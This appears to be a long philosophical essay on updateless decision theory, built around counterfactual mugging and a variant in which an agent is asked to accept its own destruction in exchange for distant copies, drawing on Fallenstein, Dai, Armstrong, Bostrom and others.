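One reader thought pressing was right, at least for anyone who takes one box in Newcomb's problem. Someone answered by asking what you should commit to before the story begins. Committing to take one box causes the predictor to put a million dollars in it, but committing to press the button doesn't save anybody.

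Fallenstein's example is a problem for agents that treat their choice as evidence about Omega's prediction, or as logically connected to it, and then condition on holding the button. A CDT agent also updates, but it leaves the button alone because its credence that humanity survived doesn't vary with the act it is considering. It sees a small harm in pressing and none in not pressing. Someone who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem can therefore ignore the argument, but it should worry someone who takes one box and hopes to keep updating.

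### Where does the zero come from?

Adding the same number to every utility shouldn't change what an agent does, because the zero point of a utility scale is arbitrary, as it is in Celsius and Fahrenheit. But if we add *k* to the utility of every outcome, pseudo-updating counts it only in the worlds where the chooser exists, so a policy's value rises by *k* times the probability that an agent with that policy exists to choose.

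In the button problem that probability is one half for both policies, so the constant makes no difference. It does matter if survival was unlikely. Suppose humanity had a 1 in 10 chance of surviving and, to keep the arithmetic simple, that Omega is perfect. Pseudo-updating values pressing at 0.1 × 999,999, or about 100,000, and not pressing at 0, so the agent presses. Now add 200,000 to every outcome. Pressing is worth about 120,000 and not pressing is worth 0.9 × 200,000 = 180,000, so the agent doesn't press, even though its preferences haven't changed. Naive updating recommends pressing both before and after the change, and SUDT recommends not pressing in either case.

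Fallenstein gives an even simpler case, in which Omega creates an agent if and only if it predicts that the agent will press a button. Under pseudo-updating, the agent presses the button if the resulting world has a utility above zero, so its existence depends on an arbitrary choice of zero point for the utility scale.

A similar fault can occur in an agent that dies after it has begun to act. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) model an agent that tries to maximize its reward. They define death as receiving no further observations or rewards, and prove that for such an agent this is equivalent to being stuck forever in a state with zero reward. An agent that knows how its environment works will try to avoid death if its rewards lie between 0 and 1. Subtracting 1 from every reward, so that they lie between −1 and 0, makes the agent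 seek death, because zero is then the highest reward it can get.

Assigning destruction a value of 0 in the self-destruction variant doesn't cause this problem, because only the difference in value between living and dying matters. If we add *k* to every outcome, including the one in which the agent dies, the values of accepting and refusing both rise by *k*, and *c* must still be above 0.01.

Fallenstein sees two ways to defend pseudo-updating. The first is that an agent might not care what happens in worlds where the version of it making the decision doesn't exist. In that case the zeros belong in its utility function, and it should press the button under SUDT too. But it would have to be indifferent even to a person who was exactly like it until five seconds ago, when Omega didn't hand that person a button. Fallenstein thinks hardly anyone has such preferences. Dai wondered about an intermediate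 position, where an agent cares less about those worlds without ignoring them. The second defense is that the zeros might be a mathematical device for expressing ordinary updating. But ordinary updating doesn't assign a utility to not existing, so it is hard to see where the zeros would come from.

The agent could also handle the button correctly by ruling out a world only if it wouldn't exist there as a chooser under *any* policy. In each of the four worlds of the button problem, a button appears under one policy or the other, so the agent keeps them all and agrees with SUDT. In counterfactual mugging, nobody is told "tails" when the coin lands heads, whatever the policy, so the agent drops the heads branch and refuses to pay, in both the standard problem and the variant. These answers suit someone who dislikes both paying Omega and pressing the button. Fallenstein rejected this rule as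 very ad hoc, because the answer could depend on which acts we list as possible. Adding a third option that nobody would choose might bring a discarded world back and change the comparison between the first two. That is a real flaw, though perhaps a less serious one than agreeing to be destroyed.

### Being destroyed is different from never existing

In the self-destruction variant, an agent's policy affects whether it lives on after it answers. It has no effect on whether the agent is there to answer. The coin lands tails half the time, and on tails Omega makes its offer to accepters and refusers alike. Pseudo-updating gives heads a value of zero, because nobody hears "tails" there, so accepting is worth

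0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0 = 0,

and refusing is worth

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5.

Naive updating assigns 0 to paying and 1 to refusing. Both rules recommend refusing, and neither uses *c*. The probability of existing as a chooser is one half under both policies, so it can't reverse the result. The variant therefore has none of the features that make updating go wrong in the button case. An agent that updates on tails may give up value as measured by the prior, but it doesn't hurt itself to improve a past it can't affect.

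An accepter that ceases to exist on tails differs from one that never exists, because it exists at the moment of choice. The sum already includes its death as a loss. The distinction also matters for quantum suicide, which one reader of Fallenstein's argument suspected pseudo-updating would inexorably lead to. In this thought experiment, a believer in many worlds enters a lottery drawn by a quantum device and rigs a machine to kill her painlessly in every branch where she loses. She expects to find herself a winner, since she survives only in the branches where she wins.

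Pseudo-updating as Fallenstein defines it doesn't recommend rigging the machine. When the woman decides whether to rig it, she exists in the common past of all the later branches, so the rule doesn't automatically assign zero to any of them. Suppose we extend the rule to assign zero to branches in which she has since died. Let winning have probability *p* and be worth *W*, and let ordinary life be worth *w*. Rigging the machine is then worth *pW*, and leaving it alone is worth *pW* + (1 − *p*)*w*. She leaves it alone if *w* is positive and rigs it if *w* is negative. The reader's suspicion is therefore partly justified, because subtracting a large enough constant from the utilities of the branches where she lives would make *w* negative for anyone.

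She would certainly rig the machine if she counted only the branches she survives and rescaled their probabilities. An agent that reasoned this way before Omega's toss would value accepting at 1 + 100*c* and refusing at 1, so it would plan to accept if *c* were above zero. The 0.01 threshold comes from counting the agent's own death as a loss. Once the agent has heard "tails", this reasoning cannot assign a value to accepting, because an accepter survives in none of the remaining branches.

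### An offer made only to people who refuse it

In Bongo's 2011 problem, the agent's policy does affect whether it ever faces the choice. If Omega predicts that you would pay it $100 when asked, it gives you $1,000. If it predicts that you wouldn't, it asks you for the $100. Omega has just asked you, and you must decide whether to pay.

If Omega predicts perfectly, people who would pay get $1,000 and never hear the request, while people who would refuse hear it, refuse, and get nothing. One commenter said he obviously wouldn't pay, since Omega had already predicted that, and he didn't see what there was to decide. Another thought that someone who decided to pay should expect to fail, because a gust of wind blowing the money out of her hands would be less surprising than Omega making a mistake.

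cousin_it thought the problem was underdetermined. Suppose that a woman would never pay, and that Omega has also decided to reward everybody. Then Omega never asks her. In formal logic, "if Omega asks, she pays" counts as true when Omega never asks, so Omega can reward her without breaking its rule. Others replied that this is not the Omega anyone had in mind.

The puzzles go away if Omega can make mistakes, because then anyone might hear the request. If Omega is right with probability *q*, a payer expects 1,000*q* − 100(1 − *q*) dollars, and a refuser expects 1,000(1 − *q*). Paying is the better policy when *q* is above 11/21 (about 0.52). At an accuracy of 0.8, payers average $780 and refusers $200.

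Someone who has heard the request and updates will refuse, because the $1,000 is no longer on offer. Pseudo-updating usually gives the same answer, but here its answer again depends on the constant. With *q* at 0.9, paying is worth 0.1 × (−$100) = −$10 and refusing is worth $0. If the agent's starting balance is −$20 instead of $0, paying is worth 0.1 × (−$120) = −$12 and refusing is worth 0.9 × (−$20) = −$18, so the agent pays.

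Bongo presented the problem as the gist of the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, and it resembles the case in which you can see that the million-dollar box is empty. Schwarz calls FDT's advice about transparent boxes "insane". He makes the same complaint about a blackmail case in which paying $1 would save you from ruin and FDT tells you not to pay. He judges the choice by what it gets the person who has to make it. A defender of FDT would reply that people with FDT's policy seldom end up in these situations.

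That reply is much stronger for Bongo's problem than for Nesov's. A payer in Bongo's problem loses $100 only when Omega makes a mistake, while a payer in the standard problem loses it half the time, even to a perfect Omega. We can see how much this matters by making the stakes destruction and copies. Suppose Omega creates a hundred unreachable copies of anyone it predicts would accept destruction, and asks only the others to be destroyed. Accepting is worth *q*(1 + 100*c*) and refusing is worth 1 + 100(1 − *q*)*c*, so accepting is better when

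*c* > (1 − *q*) / (100(2*q* − 1)).

| Omega's accuracy, *q* | Self-destruction variant: accept if *c* is above | Bongo's rules: accept if *c* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.0102 | 0.0001 |
| 0.9 | 0.0125 | 0.00125 |
| 0.75 | 0.02 | 0.005 |

If Omega predicts perfectly, an agent that cares about copies even slightly should be willing to accept, and it would never have to follow through. But in the self-destruction variant, accepting doesn't make the fatal request any rarer.

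### Creation that depended on a prediction

*You're in Newcomb's Box*, a 2011 LessWrong post, puts the agent's existence at stake. Omega shows you two boxes, each containing $100, and lets you take both or only Box B. It then tells you that a god called Prometheus created you. Prometheus looked through many blueprints for human embryos and brought to life only those he guessed would grow into people who take only Box B. His foresight was very good but imperfect.

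An agent that updates on its existence takes both boxes and is $100 better off. Suppose instead that the agent is updateless, that it values existing at *v* dollars more than never having existed, and that Prometheus is right 99% of the time. The policy of taking one box is then worth 0.99(*v* + 100), and taking both is worth 0.01(*v* + 200), so anyone who is at all glad to exist should take one box. Naive updating and pseudo-updating, which agreed about the button, disagree here. Under naive updating, the agent compares $200 with $100 and takes both boxes. Under pseudo-updating, it makes the same calculation as the updateless agent, provided it really does value never existing at zero.

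As with *c*, no formula gives *v*. The post notes that some people would hate to stop existing but wouldn't mind never having existed. A commenter added that an impartial being wouldn't mind either, since somebody else would presumably have been alive and happy instead.

A user called ArisKatsaris tested the argument with a harsher case, in which Prometheus creates only people who he thinks would choose horrible self-mutilation over a million dollars. ArisKatsaris would take the million. If Prometheus is 99.99% accurate, there may be ten thousand mutilated people for every one like him, but he already knows he isn't one of them. Another commenter thought it dangerous to update on your own existence, because no version of you can update on *not* existing, so the updates can't balance out. Someone objected that the chooser is learning from what Omega says about Prometheus, which could have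 been different. But Omega can talk only to people who exist, so this doesn't seem to remove the imbalance.

The post then replaces Prometheus with evolution. You exist because your ancestors had children, so perhaps anyone who takes one box should also have as many children as possible, by cheating or worse if necessary. The post ends by asking readers to refute this, and several gave a good answer. Evolution makes no predictions about you. It filtered your ancestors by what they did, and they weren't following an argument about trading with evolution. Unlike Prometheus's decision, evolution's past results depend little or not at all on what you would choose, so an updateless agent has little reason to treat the two alike.

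In the self-destruction variant, only the copies' existence depends on a prediction. If the coin lands heads, they exist because Omega predicted that an agent like them would accept destruction on tails. None of them has to make that choice, and the agent that does make it already existed.

Suppose, though, that Prometheus had created only people who he thought would agree to be destroyed when Omega asked. Let the agent's life before the request be worth *b* and the rest of its life be worth 1. If Prometheus is 99% accurate, a policy of accepting is worth 0.99*b* and a policy of refusing is worth 0.01(*b* + 1), so accepting is better if *b* is above about 0.01. An updateless agent that cared nothing for copies could accept, because Prometheus would have created it only if he thought it would. In the self-destruction variant, the agent has its life before the request whatever its policy.

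## Must a rational agent care about worlds that did not happen?

Someone who refuses to pay Omega after tails may be reasoning badly, because she ignores the heads branch when it ought to count, or she may be reasoning well from preferences that give that branch no weight. Decision theories usually take preferences as given, so a refusal that comes from her preferences is much harder to criticise. Her choice alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

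### Two agents that refuse alike

In SUDT's notation, let *T* be the set of worlds that fit what the agent has observed, and P(*T*) their total prior probability. An agent that updates picks the policy π with the highest value of

V(π) = [Σ P(ω) × *u*(*o*(ω, π))] / P(*T*),

where the sum runs only over worlds in *T*. Now imagine an updateless agent that keeps every world but assigns the same utility, *K*, to all those outside *T*, whatever happens in them. It values a policy at

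P(*T*) × V(π) + (1 − P(*T*)) × *K*.

If P(*T*) is the same for every policy, this is V(π) multiplied by one positive constant with another constant added, so the two agents rank all policies in the same order. In both of Omega's problems P(*T*) is one half for accepters and refusers alike. In the self-destruction variant, the updating agent compares 0 with 1 and the updateless agent compares 0.5*K* with 0.5 + 0.5*K*. Both refuse, whatever *K* is. (The equivalence fails when the policy affects whether the agent exists to choose, which is what went wrong with pseudo-updating.)

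The two agents behave differently before the toss. Suppose someone offers each of them a ticket that costs a cent and pays $1 million on heads. The updating agent buys it, but the agent that assigns *K* to heads turns it down because it doesn't care what happens there. Almost everyone would buy the ticket. So a person who says, after the coin lands tails, that she doesn't care what would have happened on heads probably did care before the toss. Either her preferences changed when the coin landed, or they were always about whichever branch turned out to be actual.

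### Can what might have been matter at all?

One defence of refusing to pay is that nobody should care about what didn't happen. The economist Paul Samuelson argued along these lines in 1952. A coin that lands heads can't also land tails, so he saw no reason why a choice between two prizes on heads should depend on the prizes on tails. Bradley and Stefánsson (2015) call the assumption that only the actual world matters "ethical actualism" in *Counterfactual Desirability*.

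They think the assumption is false. Suppose a hospital has one kidney and two patients, Ann and Bob, who need it equally and have an equal right to it. Ann gets the kidney and Bob dies. Most people would find this less bad if the hospital had held a fair lottery, because then Bob would have had a chance. They judge what happened partly by something that didn't happen, Bob winning the lottery. Standard expected utility theory can't represent this preference, because it values the lottery at 0.5*u*(Ann gets it) + 0.5*u*(Bob gets it), and the average of two numbers can't be higher than both of them.

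Bradley and Stefánsson distinguish ethical actualism from separability, the principle that how good things would be on heads doesn't depend on how they would be on tails. They show that, in Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, an agent maximises expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy both principles. They find both unreasonable and conclude that rationality doesn't require maximising expected utility.

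This gives someone who pays Omega a defence that doesn't rely on UDT. She can update on tails and still think that tails is a better result if she would have won $10,000 on heads. If each dollar she would have won is worth more than a cent to her, she should pay. But Bradley and Stefánsson only remove an objection to such preferences. They don't argue that a rational person must have them, and someone who places no value on the lost winnings breaks none of their rules.

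Their reasons are also weaker when the agent must die. One is regret, which makes unemployment worse for a person who could have chosen a safer job. Fear of regret might persuade someone to give up $100, but it is a poor reason to die. Fairness can matter to how we judge a death, as it does in Bob's case. But the lottery gave Bob himself a chance to live. Omega's agent lives on heads whatever its policy, so accepting gives a chance only to copies that, after tails, will never exist.

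A related worry is that preferences about what might have been are incoherent. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, consider a doctor choosing between a standard drug and an experimental one. Her utility may depend both on how the patient fares and on how he would have fared on the other drug. She might think it worse to kill a patient whom the standard drug would have saved than to lose one whom the experimental drug would have saved.

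Critics have used Russian roulette to make such preferences look absurd. Suppose one game kills you with probability 1/6 and another with probability 1/7. Surviving the first counts for 1 if the second would have killed you, surviving the second counts for 1/2 if the first would have killed you, and nothing else counts. If the two results are independent, the first game is worth 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42 and the second 1/2 × 6/7 × 1/6 = 3/42, so someone with these preferences should choose the deadlier game. Koch and colleagues reply that the same numbers could make sense for a judge who cares more about the harm cash bail does than about the rearrests it prevents.

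They prove that, if the description of an outcome includes what would have happened under other decisions, these preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the standard conditions for representing someone as maximising expected utility. Adding one more axiom reduces the theory to ordinary utility. An agent can therefore be coherent whether or not it cares about what might have been.

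The result gives little support for paying Omega, though. The counterfactuals in Koch and colleagues' theory are the results of other decisions the agent could have made. After tails, an agent that pays could have kept the $100 instead, and the theory allows it to care about that. But the $10,000 depends on the coin landing heads, which is a different kind of counterfactual.

### Wanting one's future self to care

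In a discussion of UDT, the LessWrong user SforSingularity said that he didn't care about possible worlds other than the one he was in, so he might as well update. Dai accepted that this might be true of him, but thought it was a bad general principle. Anyone who expects to meet Omega would want her future self to care about the other branch, because that makes her better off now.

This reply works even if SforSingularity's preferences never change. Before the toss he doesn't know which branch will be actual, so by his own preferences he should want to become a payer. In the self-destruction variant with *c* at 0.5, he would value a commitment to accept at 25.5 and refusing at 1, but he would want to break the commitment on tails. Dai's argument shows that SforSingularity's earlier and later selves disagree, but not that the later one is wrong. Dai also admitted that UDT may be too alien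 for a person to adopt, in which case that person's future self will keep the money whatever she wants now.

Another comment in the exchange objected that the preference itself depends on "the world I am actually in", which may be hard to define if reality contains many worlds. The people in each world think of theirs as the real one, and nobody has enough information to say exactly which she is in. Omega's announcement rules out heads, but the agent still can't tell exactly which of the remaining worlds is hers.

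Leong saw no inconsistency in an agent that cares about a counterfactual self only if, for all it knows, it might be that self, and he asked a defender of paying why those values weren't valid. In reply, cousin_it proposed what became the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma. It persuaded Leong that never caring about any other counterfactual self isn't a viable position, and that caring only in problems of that kind would be unprincipled.

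That seems hasty, since even a purely self-interested agent can have a reason to pay in the dilemma. The dilemma, like cousin_it's side bet, measures how agents fare in actual money. It gives nobody a reason to value for its own sake a branch that didn't happen.

Another defence of indifference is that a benefit is no use to someone who isn't there to enjoy it. Nesov replied to a similar argument that people do care about worlds they are absent from. Nobody would accept a penny a day for life if everyone else would be tortured forever after her death. This is a good answer, and it matters to an agent deciding whether to be destroyed. But the world after one's death is real, so a person can care deeply about it and still be indifferent to the world where the coin landed heads, which did not happen.

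A commenter on Fallenstein's post about l-zombies suggested that neither side has to be mistaken. If your preferences depend on whether you physically exist, the version of you on heads and the version on tails want different things, and they can bargain in the usual way. Nesov had described a bargain that might work between an agent that exists only on heads and another that exists only on tails. Each can produce either one unit of what it wants or, say, two units of what the other wants. If each produces what the other wants, both get two units instead of one. A critic objected that this was just a prisoner's dilemma spread over two worlds, and that Nesov hadn't explained what would make the agents cooperate.

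In counterfactual mugging, the agent on tails pays, and the agent on heads can give it nothing in return. An agent that rejects any deal that leaves it worse off will therefore refuse to give up $100, let alone its life. The two versions could agree on a policy if neither yet knew which it was, but an updateless agent already reasons as if it didn't know.

### Selfish values

Most people who refused to be destroyed would probably say that they care about themselves. Dai's *Where do selfish values come from?* describes three designs for an agent that could care about itself.

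- A perception-based agent cares only about what it perceives. Dai's example is AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that maximises the reward it receives.
- A description-based agent has a fixed utility function over the whole world, which includes a detailed description of the agent and favours whoever fits it.
- A shifting agent starts by caring about everyone. Each time it observes something, it stops caring about anyone who hasn't observed the same thing.

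Perception-based and shifting agents refuse Omega, and would want to redesign themselves if they expected the offer. Description-based agents don't have this problem, but Dai doubts that people start out that way, because nobody is born with a detailed description of herself. He thinks we may have one of the other designs, or may have started with one and then changed ourselves.

The self-destruction variant separates the designs further.

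| Design | Standard problem, before the toss | Standard problem, after tails | Variant, before the toss | Variant, after tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception-based | wants to pay | refuses | wants to refuse | refuses |
| Description-based | wants to pay | pays | accepts only if enough copies fit the description | the same |
| Shifting | wants to pay | refuses | wants to accept, if the copies share its memories | refuses |

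A perception-based agent will never perceive the copies, so its *c* is 0. It refuses destruction both before and after the toss, and never wishes it were different. It faces the conflict that troubles Dai when asked for $100, but not when asked to accept destruction.

One reader thought Dai had made selfishness sound more complicated than it is, since a brain can refer to the person it belongs to without describing her. In the same way, a memory address refers to whatever its computer stores there, even after you move the machine. On this view, a selfish person has a fixed concern for one individual, which can include that individual's counterfactual selves, so she can pay Omega for selfish reasons. Selfishness alone therefore doesn't explain why people refuse.

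Another comment shows that selfishness can make your earlier and later preferences conflict even without counterfactual worlds. Suppose you are about to be copied, and one of the two resulting people will choose between one unit of pleasure for themselves and two units for the other. Beforehand, you are equally likely to be either, so you want the chooser to be generous, because your expected pleasure is then 0.5 × 2 = 1 rather than 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. But after the copying, a selfish chooser takes the one unit. Both people are real, so the conflict comes from a change in whom "me" refers to.

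Dai didn't know what a person should do about this. A person could freeze her selfish values so that later observations can't change them. She could decide that changing them was a mistake and rewind them, but rewinding to before her first observation would leave her with no selfishness. Or, because she prefers a decision theory that isn't too alien, she could keep one that looks irrational.

Dai was no more certain in 2023, when he put this first in a list of open problems with UDT. UDT avoids the conflict by assuming that an agent's values never refer to "me, here, now", but human values seem to. As Dai has explained elsewhere, a UDT agent may value one copy more than another, but its values can't change in response to what it sees. It can therefore have a *c* of 0 from the start, but it can't start with a *c* of 1 and then decide, on hearing "tails", that only the survivor in front of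 Omega matters.

In a reply to the list, one person compared selfishness to a kind of impatience that makes someone's present self overrule her plans, and argued that it is irrational not to commit in advance to caring about one's copies, since doing so is always sensible. Somebody else asked whether unselfish values are just as inconsistent in an agent that updates, and they are. A perfectly impartial person who means to give all her money to charity would want to commit to paying Omega, but if she updates after the coin lands tails, she will keep the $100 for charity. So removing selfishness doesn't remove the conflict in the standard problem.

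Dai still thinks it is unsettled whether a human should pay, but is more confident that people should build AIs that do. A participant in that discussion replied that we should separate three questions: whether not updating is rational, whether we should build machines that don't update, and whether advanced machines will commit themselves to not updating.

### Caring a little

An agent could give the heads branch a reduced weight instead of ignoring it or counting it in full. Dai suggested this in reply to Fallenstein, and tested it on a counterfactual mugging where the price is $100 and the prize is $101. A fully updateless agent pays, because the policy is worth 0.5 × $101 − 0.5 × $100, or 50 cents. An agent who cares somewhat less about the other world, or about the version of herself in it, would not pay.

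Let *w* be the weight that an agent who has seen tails gives to a benefit on heads, relative to the same benefit on tails. The agent pays if *w* times the prize exceeds the price. Dai's stakes require a *w* above 100/101, or about 0.99, while Nesov's require only a *w* above 0.01. We therefore learn very little about how much an agent cares about the world that did not happen from seeing it pay in the standard problem. In the self-destruction variant, the agent accepts when 100*cw* exceeds 1.

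| Weight on heads, *w* | Pay $100 if the prize is above | Accept destruction if *c* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | $200 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | $1,000 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | $10,000 | 1 |
| 0 | no prize is enough | no value is enough |

If *c* is 0.0101, the hundred copies are together worth 1.01 lives, and the variant becomes Dai's $101 case with lives instead of dollars. Someone with a *w* of 0.5 would readily pay $100 in Nesov's problem, but would refuse to die unless each copy were worth more than a fiftieth of her life.

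An agent that gives heads a reduced weight is still inconsistent over time. Before the toss, an agent with *w* = 0.5 wants to commit to paying for any prize above $100, but on tails it refuses unless the prize is above $200. Dai's $101 prize falls in this gap. The gap is narrower than for an agent that ignores heads completely, and it closes only when *w* is 1.

Dai also suggested dividing the utility function into an other-regarding part, which would ignore observations as UDT does, and a self-regarding part, which would change with them. Someone who wanted the money for herself would then refuse Omega, and someone who would give it all to charity would pay. Someone who would give away a fixed share of any money she had, and who valued every dollar equally, would pay in the standard problem if that share were above 1%, but at Dai's stakes only if it were above 99%.

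In the self-destruction variant, Dai's division implies that identifying more closely with the copies can give a person less reason to die for them. After tails, the agent still counts the copies' value to it as other people, but no longer counts their value as further versions of itself, so only the other-regarding part of *c* has to be above 0.01. A woman who values each copy as much as her own life, purely because it would be her, refuses, while one who thinks of the copies as strangers whose lives are worth 0.02 each to her accepts. Before the toss, the woman who refuses would also have wanted to commit herself to accepting.

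### An agent taken by surprise

Stastny (2023) asks what could lead someone who isn't already updateless to act as if she were, in *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT*. One motive is the advantage of committing in advance to whatever one would have wanted to commit to. This doesn't help an agent that is "born into" the problem and learns about it only after the toss. It may not help an agent that has made the commitment either. If Omega made its prediction before the agent committed, an agent that started out with CDT won't pay, because its commitment can't have caused the prediction, but one that started out with EDT may pay, because its commitment is evidence of what Omega predicted.

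Another possible motive for paying is caring about counterfactual worlds for their own sake, which can move agents born into the problem to pay. But Stastny says this motive doesn't work for orthodox CDT agents, and works for others only if they give enough credence to there being a world where the coin landed the other way. He also finds it nonsensical to care about impossible worlds. Someone with this motive might therefore accept destruction when the outcome depends on a coin toss, but refuse when it depends on a digit of pi, because a world where that digit is different is impossible.

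The possibility of being Omega's simulation can persuade even a CDT agent to pay. Stastny points out that Omega could remove this motive by simulating an agent that decides the same way but has different goals, since the simulation would then have no reason to benefit the original. The last motive he considers for adopting UDT is that every alternative seems worse. He thinks most of the strength of the case for UDT comes from this motive, because theories that update need rules for drawing conclusions from one's own existence, which he finds dubious. Even so, he sees no compelling reason to set aside logical facts that one has always known.

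*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (DiGiovanni, 2024) defends the kind of agent that Stastny is inclined to reject, one that updates on its own existence and then follows EDT. DiGiovanni tests this agent on a set of bets involving a woman called Beauty. After a fair coin toss on Sunday, scientists will wake her once on heads and twice on tails, and she can't tell the awakenings apart. On Sunday she can take a bet that wins about $15 on heads and loses about $15 on tails. At each awakening she can take another that loses about $20 on heads and wins about $5 on tails.

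If she takes every bet, she loses about $5 however the coin lands, yet each bet looks worth taking when it is offered. On one way of updating, she wakes thinking tails is twice as likely as heads, because tails brings two awakenings. She also expects to make the same choice at both awakenings, so the later bet is worth 1/3 × (−$20) + 2/3 × $10 = $0, and small changes to the stakes make it slightly favourable.

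DiGiovanni doesn't think the certain loss proves her irrational. If she can commit on Sunday, she will commit to taking only the Sunday bet. If she can't, she has to choose on waking among the acts still open to her, using the beliefs she has then. He sees no reason for her to choose as if it were still Sunday, because the world in which the coin landed the other way "simply doesn't exist". He concedes that he can't call someone wrong for treating choosing by the prior as a basic principle, but he doesn't accept that principle himself.

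He makes the same distinction in counterfactual mugging, where an agent should commit to paying if it gets the chance but needn't pay if it is born into the problem. In the self-destruction variant, the right answer would then depend on when the agent hears of the offer. With *c* at 1, an agent that can bind itself the day before should do so, and Omega will destroy it if the coin lands tails. If the same agent first hears of the offer after the coin has landed tails, it should refuse.

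## What are copies worth to an agent that can never reach them?

Even an agent that gives the heads branch its full weight needs a value for *c* before it can answer Omega. To see where that value might come from, suppose Omega flips no coin and offers a guaranteed trade in which the agent dies and a hundred copies of it come to life outside its light cone. If the copies' values add up, the agent should accept when 100*c* is greater than 1. This is the same 0.01 threshold as before, so an updateless agent that values copies this way accepts in the self-destruction variant exactly when it would give its life for a hundred copies it could never reach.

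### One coupon, several prices

An agent's attitude to its copies can change what it should do even when nobody's life is at stake. *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2017) shows this with the Sleeping Beauty problem, which is also the set-up behind DiGiovanni's bets. Beauty wakes once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails. At each waking she can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. Philosophers disagree about whether she should think, on waking, that the probability of tails is 1/2 or 2/3. Armstrong doesn't take a side and asks how much she should pay for the coupon. She can't tell the wakings apart, so she will give the same answer at each.

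Suppose that Beauty adds up the gains from all her wakings. At a price of £*x*, buying is worth

0.5 × 2(1 − *x*) + 0.5 × (−*x*) = 1 − 1.5*x*,

so she should buy below £2/3. If she treats each waking as a separate person and averages their gains, buying is worth

0.5 × (1 − *x*) + 0.5 × (−*x*) = 0.5 − *x*,

and her limit is £1/2.

Selfishness is harder to define. Armstrong considers a version with no original Beauty, in which a machine creates one person on heads and two on tails. The two possible people are Sleeping Beauty and Snow White. On tails both exist, and a selfish Beauty ignores Snow White's winnings. On heads only one of them exists, with equal probability. If Beauty doesn't care about a world containing only Snow White, buying is worth 0.25 × (−*x*) + 0.5 × (1 − *x*) to her, so she will pay at most £2/3. Armstrong calls this physical selfishness. A psychologically selfish Beauty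 regards a lone Snow White as herself, so she counts that loss too and will pay at most £1/2.

Armstrong's general rule is anthropic decision theory, which he describes as a version of UDT and FDT for problems about one's own existence or position. The agent uses the probabilities an outsider would give, here one half for each side of the coin. It also accepts any claim linking its choice to other agents' choices that comes true if they all believe it, such as "we will all answer alike". Then it maximises expected utility. A CDT agent can object that the answer given at one waking doesn't cause the answer given at another.

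Beauty's answer affects what each version of her wins, but not how many versions there are. In Omega's offer, the number of copies depends on the agent's answer, so these attitudes lead to different choices. An agent that is selfish in either sense has a *c* of 0 and refuses, because on heads it is still alive and has no need to identify with anyone else. If the copies' lives are as good as the rest of its own, an agent that adds up the welfare of all its copies has a *c* of 1 and accepts.

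Armstrong also describes agents devoted to a single cause, who value their own lives only as a means to it. If the cause is to tend one particular garden, copies beyond the light cone are useless and *c* is 0. If the cause is to have as many gardens as possible, anywhere, a copy may be worth as much as the original.

An agent that averages over itself and its copies gains nothing from the copies on heads, because 101 lives worth 1 each have the same average as one such life. On tails, accepting leaves nobody to average over, so the average is undefined and the agent must separately assign a value *e* to a world without any version of itself. Accepting is then worth 0.5 + 0.5*e* and refusing is worth 1, so the agent refuses unless it thinks that world is better than one in which it survives.

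The answer can change if the average includes other people. Armstrong finds that Beauty's limit rises from £1/2 towards £2/3 as the number of others she counts grows, and the number of others matters here too. Suppose two other people exist with lives worth 1 each, while the agent's life and each copy's are worth 2. Refusing gives an average of 4/3, or about 1.33. Accepting gives an average of 204/103 on heads and 1 on tails, for an expected average of about 1.49, so the agent should accept. With only one other person, refusing gives 1.5 and accepting gives about 1.495, so the agent should refuse. If everybody's life is worth the same, the agent's choice doesn't change the average, and the agent is indifferent to its own death. Averaging therefore gives no fixed *c*, because what a copy adds depends on who else exists.

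### Do a hundred identical lives count a hundred times?

The agent with a *c* of 1 assumes that the hundredth copy is worth as much as the first. In *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* (2009), Dai gives a reason to doubt this. In his thought experiment, Omega tells you that your world is a simulation, and that a hundred identical simulations are running in perfect step in different places. The organisation that maintains them is running out of money. It can keep one and shut down the other ninety-nine, or it can take a gamble that has a 1 in 100 chance of keeping them all and otherwise loses them all. If every copy counts in full, the two options are equally good. Dai would prefer to keep one for certain, and guesses that most people would too. He calls this intuition "identical copy immortality", meaning that losing the other copies doesn't matter much as long as one lives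 on.

One reader attributed this preference to ordinary caution, since a sure gain often seems better than a small chance of one a hundred times larger. Another replied that caution about money makes sense because the first $100 is worth more to you than the last. Someone who is cautious about copies still has to explain why the first copy should be worth more than the last.

Dai's preference is compatible with either accepting or refusing Omega's offer. Let L(*n*) be the value of *n* identical lives, with L(0) = 0 and L(1) = 1. Preferring the certain copy implies only that L(100) is less than 100. In the self-destruction variant, accepting is worth 0.5 × L(101) and refusing is worth 1, so the agent should accept if L(101) is above 2. Many ways of discounting the extra copies still make 101 lives worth more than twice as much as one.

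| How identical lives add up | L(101) | Average *c* | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every life counts in full | 101 | 1 | accept |
| Value grows as the square root of the number | 10.05 | 0.09 | accept |
| Each tenfold increase adds one life's worth | 3.00 | 0.02 | accept |
| Each life counts half as much as the one before | just under 2 | just under 0.01 | refuse |
| Only the first life counts | 1 | 0 | refuse |

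A person has to discount copies very steeply before she refuses on this ground alone.

Bostrom (2006) argues in *Quantity of experience* that two identical brains have two experiences. He rejects Unification, the view that they share one. If Unification were true, the copies would add no experience whose value the agent could discount. Copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain, so on that score there would be no reason to object. And if the universe is infinite, as it may well be, every possible human brain state probably exists somewhere already, so under Unification nobody could cause any new pain or pleasure.

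*the ethics of copying conscious states and the many worlds* gives a different reason for ignoring copies, which is that the number of physical copies of an experience isn't well defined and so can't matter. Bostrom does discuss a case where counting is difficult. He imagines splitting every wire of a conscious computer lengthwise and sliding in insulation until there are two computers, and he argues that partway through there can be a fractional number of experiences. But a fractional number is still meaningful, and Omega's hundred copies are presumably separate enough to count.

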